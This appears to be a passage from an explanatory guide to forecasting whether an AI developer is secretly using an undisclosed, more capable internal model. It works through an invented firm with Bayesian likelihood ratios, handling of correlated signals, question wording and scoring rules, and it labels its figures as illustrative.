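Investors, journalists and regulators can also ask the firm directly. A vague question is nearly useless, since almost any firm would deny "secretly using advanced AI".

A better question for the firm is whether any employee can use a model that clearly outperforms the best one the firm sells or could openly buy. This question is harder to evade, and a listed company that answers it falsely in a filing risks legal trouble. The figures below are invented.

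| Answer | Firms with an undisclosed private model | Firms without one | Probability after the answer, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 1% | 96% |
| Refuses to answer | 45% | 39% | 33% |
| No | 5% | 60% | 3% |

A refusal to answer is weak evidence because many firms with no undisclosed model also refuse on principle. A "yes" is also weaker evidence when firms have a reason to boast. If 10% of firms without such a model would claim to have one, for instance before selling shares, a "yes" raises the probability that the firm has one only to 68%.

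The next questions should find out when the AI use began, how far it extends and whether it could have caused the signals.

| Question | Answer that favours undisclosed advanced use | Answer that favours another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best model your staff can use, and when did they get it? | A model well beyond any on sale, in use before the results improved | A public model, or a private one that arrived after the results improved |
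| What share of your internal AI use last month ran on unreleased models? | Most of it | Almost none |
| How long do your AI agents work without a person steering them, and on what? | Days, on research that the firm publicly credits to its staff | Minutes, on coding help that the firm has already described |
| What proportion of changes to your training process does a human expert review? | A small and falling proportion | Nearly all of them |
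| Which AI companies do you pay, and can others buy the same models? | A private arrangement, or bills far too large for the AI use the firm has described | Ordinary contracts that match its public statements |
| Which teams got access first, and which teams sped up first? | The same teams, in the same order | Teams without access sped up just as early |

The fifth question is the most useful for a bank or trading house, which is more likely to be hiding wide use of bought models than a model of its own. The question about human review applies only to firms that train models.

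An outsider should ask who has checked a firm's answers and what those people were not allowed to see. The outsider should also ask the firm for dates and numbers that later filings, system cards or former employees could contradict.

The answers may also confirm that the firm had undisclosed advanced AI but show that the outsider misjudged its effects. Suppose a developer admits that one team has had a far better private model since March, but every other team also sped up in March. Something else, such as a new data centre, probably caused most of the speed-up.

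## A complete assessment of an invented firm

Larkfield is an invented AI developer that sells access to its own models. A forecaster who follows Larkfield and eleven other developers wants to know whether Larkfield's staff are secretly using a much better model than any it has announced. Every number about Larkfield is illustrative, including the likelihood ratios.

### Wording the question

"Is Larkfield secretly using advanced AI?" is a poor forecasting question because two people could know everything about the firm and still disagree about the answer. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, includes a test named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it definitively. This one fails because a clairvoyant would first have to ask what "advanced" means.

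Loose wording can make a prediction hard to judge years later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made from cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because nobody had defined "regularly" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

The forecaster writes the question on 4 January 2027, before any of the signals appear.

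| Part of the question | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, Larkfield's staff used a model in their work for at least 30 days in a row that scored at least 10 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than any model the firm had publicly described by then |
| Evidence that counts | Larkfield's system cards, risk reports and stock market filings, a published assessment by outsiders with access to its internal models, or a finding by a court or regulator |
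| Deadline for the evidence | 30 June 2028 |
| If the model has no score on the index | Two specialists, named in advance, compare it with the firm's other models on whatever tests exist |
| Borderline cases | Safety testing does not count as work, and a model that Larkfield has described but not released counts as disclosed |

Ten points is about eight months of progress at 15 points a year, or four times the average gap METR found at the largest developers in early 2026. An ordinary delay before release would therefore not produce a gap this large. The claim covers only the model's capability, so the forecaster would need a separate question about whether Larkfield uses AI far more widely than it has disclosed.

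The sources have to be ones that will publish the answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and had an expert check the outcomes of 100 of them. The expert judged that three had to be annulled because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one question, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the data needed.

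The forecaster also has to decide how to resolve the question if no evidence ever appears. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the truth is too uncertain, and nobody gets a score. That rule would work badly here because firms rarely prove that they have no secret model. Almost every scored question would be one where the suspicion was right, so someone who always answered 90% would look like an excellent forecaster.

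The forecaster therefore adds a public question, which asks whether any of the listed sources will report by the deadline that the claim is true. If none does, the answer is No. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* has the same form. It resolved No without anyone having to establish what the companies had built in private.

The claim and the public question need different probabilities. Suppose that, by the deadline, reports would correctly identify half of the developers with such undisclosed use and wrongly identify 1% of the others. A forecaster who gives the claim 5% should then give the public question (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.95 × 0.01), or about 3%.

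### Choosing the prior

Forecasters often set a prior probability by counting how often the claim was true in a reference class, a group of similar cases. Here, the forecaster finds 40 half-year periods at comparable developers for which later disclosures reveal what staff were using. Two of them meet the ten-point threshold, so the prior is 5%.

Two cases out of 40 is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 17%, and the count omits any case that stayed secret. Other reference classes are also defensible. The rate might be 1% among all companies that train AI models, most of which are far from the frontier, or 20% among leading developers that have already withheld a model. If the claim were only that Larkfield has *some* better model in-house, the prior for a frontier developer should be far higher than any of these rates.

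Some reference classes are too crude to use. Bosse and colleagues note that about 30% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve Yes, but that figure mostly reflects which questions people choose to ask.

Asking experts doesn't remove the problem either. In METR's survey on a threefold acceleration in AI progress, the experts' median probability was more than double the superforecasters', and some participants seem to have understood the terms differently despite careful definitions. Experts on a panel can also err in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on a hard coding benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

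The one prior to avoid is zero. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, Schweitzer describes how CIA analysts in the 1970s used Bayes' rule to estimate the chance of war in the Middle East. He warns that once any probability in the calculation is zero, no later evidence can raise the probability of the hypothesis above zero.

### Adding the signals

By July 2027 the forecaster has seen three signals. Larkfield's newest released model is well above the firm's earlier trend, a filing shows that Larkfield has moved computing power from customers to internal work, and the firm has frozen hiring.

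| Signal | Developers with such undisclosed use | Other developers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores at least six points above trend | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Compute moved to internal work | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Hiring freeze | 36% | 30% | 1.2 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 7.2. The prior odds of 1 to 19 become 7.2 to 19, a probability of about 27%.

That calculation is right only if the signals are independent, both among developers with undisclosed use and among those without it. The first two are not independent, because a developer that moves chips from customers to large experiments will often get better models by doing so, even with no secret AI involved. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate how often the two signals appear together.

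Suppose unusual benchmark gains and a compute move appear together at 45% of developers with undisclosed use and 15% of the others. Their joint likelihood ratio is then 3, not 6. In each group, three-quarters of the developers with unusual gains have also moved compute, so the move adds no further evidence once the gains are known. Multiplying by the third signal's ratio of 1.2 gives a combined ratio of 3.6 and a probability of about 16%.

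Dependence between the signals can also strengthen the evidence. If only 5% of developers without undisclosed use showed both signals, because most of them move compute when their research is going badly, the joint ratio would be 9.

Many people miss this kind of overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked experimental subjects to form estimates from several reports, some of which repeated the same information. They measured the mistake on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 when the reports overlapped and 0.05 when they did not. Higher stakes barely helped, with a median of 0.65, but the median was 0 in a less complex version of the task. A forecaster may therefore do better with a few groups of related signals than with one long list.

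When items seemed to overlap, Schweitzer's analysts used a cruder rule and rated only one of them. For Larkfield, this rule gives the right ratio if the forecaster keeps the benchmark gains, but too low a ratio if they keep the compute move.

### The new data centre

In August the forecaster learns that Larkfield opened a large data centre in March, two months before its scores jumped. Suppose one developer in five opens such a data centre in a given half-year, whether or not it has undisclosed use.

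| Group of developers | Both signals appear, with undisclosed use | Both signals appear, without it | Joint likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 15% | 3 |
| With a new large data centre | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Without one | 41% | 8.8% | 4.7 |

Larkfield now belongs in the second row. New chips let a firm run more internal experiments and train better models, so both signals are common in that row even without secret AI. This alternative explanation lowers the joint ratio to 1.5, the combined ratio to 1.8, and the probability to about 9%, an effect called explaining away.

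The innocent explanation benefits slightly from the assumption that both kinds of developer open data centres equally often. A firm with a valuable secret model would want more chips to run it, so opening a data centre may itself be weak evidence of undisclosed use.

### The company's report

In February 2028 Larkfield states in a risk report that its staff used an unreleased model in their research from 1 March to 20 June 2027, and that the model scored 12 points above the best one the company had described at the time. If half of developers with undisclosed use would publish such a report and 1% of the others would, the report has a likelihood ratio of 50. The odds of undisclosed use rise from 1.8:19 to 90:19, and the probability rises to about 83%.

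The remaining 17% covers the chance that the report is wrong or misleading. Larkfield may have tested the model under generous conditions, for example, or counted safety testing as research. If Larkfield were about to sell shares, and so had a reason to boast, the ratio might be only 10 and the probability 49%. An outside assessor who had used the model could remove most of this doubt.

The next table repeats the calculation with the two other priors.

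| Stage | Combined likelihood ratio | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Three signals, treated as independent | 7.2 | 7% | 27% | 64% |
| Benchmark gains and compute move treated as a pair | 3.6 | 4% | 16% | 47% |
| New data centre found | 1.8 | 2% | 9% | 31% |
| Company's report published | 90 | 48% | 83% | 96% |

Until the report comes out, the prior matters more than anything the forecaster learns about Larkfield. With a 5% prior, finding the data centre changes the probability by about 7 percentage points. At the same stage, starting from a prior of 20% instead of 1% changes it by 29 points. A forecaster with a spare week in August 2027 should probably look for more comparable cases rather than refine the ratio for the hiring freeze, because leaving the freeze out would only lower the probability from 9% to 7%.

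### Mistakes that would change the answer

The 27% came from counting one cause twice, and a forecaster can make the same mistake with news coverage. Suppose a newspaper reports Larkfield's benchmark gains. If the forecaster treats the story as a new signal with a ratio of 3, the 16% becomes 36%, even though the story contains no new information about the firm.

Choosing the firm after seeing its success is a less obvious way to count evidence twice. The forecaster had listed Larkfield among twelve developers before its scores jumped. Someone who first noticed Larkfield because of the jump might decide that it is clearly unusual and start from 20%. They would then be counting the jump in both the prior and a likelihood ratio, and their estimate after three signals would be 47% instead of 16%.

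A forecaster attached to the suspicion may respond to the data centre evidence by changing the hypothesis, conceding that perhaps Larkfield has no better model but insisting that it must be using AI far more widely than it admits. That could be true, but it is a different claim with its own prior and likelihood ratios, so the forecaster has to start again. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of earlier CIA experiments, observed that analysts tend to turn to a new hypothesis when the old one no longer seems suitable as worded.

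A hypothesis can also change because time passes. Zlotnick points out that a claim about a government's *current* policy means something slightly different in February than in January, so old evidence loses some of its value. Fixed dates prevent this in the Larkfield question. If the company's report had described a model that staff first used in September 2027, it would have helped little in judging what they were using in the spring. Forecasters who prefer a moving window, such as "within the next 30 days", can do as Schweitzer's analysts did, dropping the older ratings and recalculating from their starting probabilities with only the evidence from a fixed recent period.

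The opposite mistake is to accept a rival explanation without testing it, as a sceptic might by putting the probability at 9% on hearing about the data centre. The new chips can explain the gains only if they were working early enough to contribute to the new model. If electricity records showed that the building was nearly idle until July, Larkfield should be grouped with the developers that had no new data centre. The joint ratio would then be 4.7 and the probability about 23%. Before checking, the forecaster should consider the two results about equally likely, because roughly half of all developers with Larkfield's three signals would have a working new data centre.

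Zlotnick gives a military example of how an analyst can fit new evidence into an untested explanation. A large country threatens a small neighbour and moves troops to the border. An analyst who has already concluded that the large country is only applying pressure will see the troop movement as more pressure, and will judge it almost as likely without an invasion as with one. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the troop movement barely changes the analyst's estimate of the chance of invasion.

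### Keeping a record

The forecaster should record each signal when it appears, before knowing how the question resolves. Schweitzer's analysts summarised each item in a sentence or two with its date and source, then rated how probable it was under each hypothesis. For Larkfield, the record should also list which earlier signals might share a cause with the new one. Anyone who disagrees with the final 9% can then find the ratio they dispute.

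The record should also include expected signals that fail to appear. Schweitzer handled this by adding an item, when necessary, about how likely it was that only the listed events would have occurred and been visible. For instance, if the absence of any leak about Larkfield by August 2027 had a ratio of 0.8, it would lower the 9% to about 7%.

If several people contribute, it helps to keep their names off the estimates. When the CIA charts showed which analyst had produced each line, a few analysts adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted.

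### Scoring the forecast

Scores should reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. An obvious rule is to give them a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened, but this encourages exaggeration. Someone who believes that the public question has a 5% chance of resolving Yes would expect 0.905 points for saying 5% and 0.95 for saying 0%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls a rule "proper" if honest forecasts give the best score on average. The site bases its own scores on one such rule, the logarithmic score:

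score = ln(probability given to the outcome that happened)

A perfect forecast gets 0, and worse forecasts get more negative numbers.

In August 2027 the careful forecaster gives the claim a 9% probability, which implies about 5% for the public question. A careless colleague who multiplied all the ratios and never looked for a data centre gives the claim 27%, which implies about 14%. In February 2028 Larkfield's report resolves the public question as Yes, although the claim is still only 83% probable. The careful forecaster scores −3.00 and the colleague −1.97, so the colleague's carelessness led to a better score.

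One outcome is weak evidence about which method is better. If both people forecast 100 similar cases and five resolve Yes, the careful forecaster's total score is about −20 and the colleague's about −24. Smaller differences between forecasters take many more cases to detect. The forecaster should therefore ask the same question about all twelve developers every six months, but these are not twelve independent tests if the same events affect several developers.

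Metaculus also averages each person's score over the whole period a question was due to be open, so moving to 99% on the morning of Larkfield's report would earn almost no points.

### When the truth never becomes public

If Larkfield had never published its report, the public question would have resolved No in June 2028, and the forecaster's probability for the claim would have fallen from 9% to about 5%. The forecaster could still have scored the public question, but would never have found out whether the claim was true.

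Forecasts about visible consequences can be scored sooner. For example, the forecaster might estimate that Larkfield's next release has a 70% chance of gaining at least ten points if the firm has been using a much better model, and a 15% chance if not. If the claim has a 9% probability, the overall chance of such a gain is about 20%, and everyone will know the result within months. A gain that large would raise the probability of the claim to about 31%. Several predictions like this test whether the forecaster understands how secret AI use would appear from outside, though they don't settle the claim.

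Another option is to score forecasters against one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. People who expect the other group to work hard and forecast well have a reason to do the same. In the preprint's randomised experiment on questions with known answers, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, and both did better than people with no incentive to be accurate.

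The method suits Larkfield less well, because the best evidence about a secret may be private. A forecaster who hears about the model from one of its engineers has a reason to ignore the tip if the other group won't have heard it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people in the other group had an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.5%. A large team can therefore be expected to find an obscure article in a foreign language, but it has almost no chance of learning about a confidential conversation.

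*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) instead describes a market in which people forecast one after another, with some chance that the market closes after each forecast. Most participants are paid according to how close they came to the last forecast, whose maker had seen more information than they had. This gives the engineer's contact a better reason to use the tip, since it may persuade later forecasters. Settling an ordinary prediction market at its own final price is riskier. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what the shares are worth.

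Forecasters can also agree without being accurate. If everyone has read the same exaggerated story about Larkfield, both groups may settle on 60%, predict each other's forecasts almost perfectly and score very well, whether or not the secret model exists.
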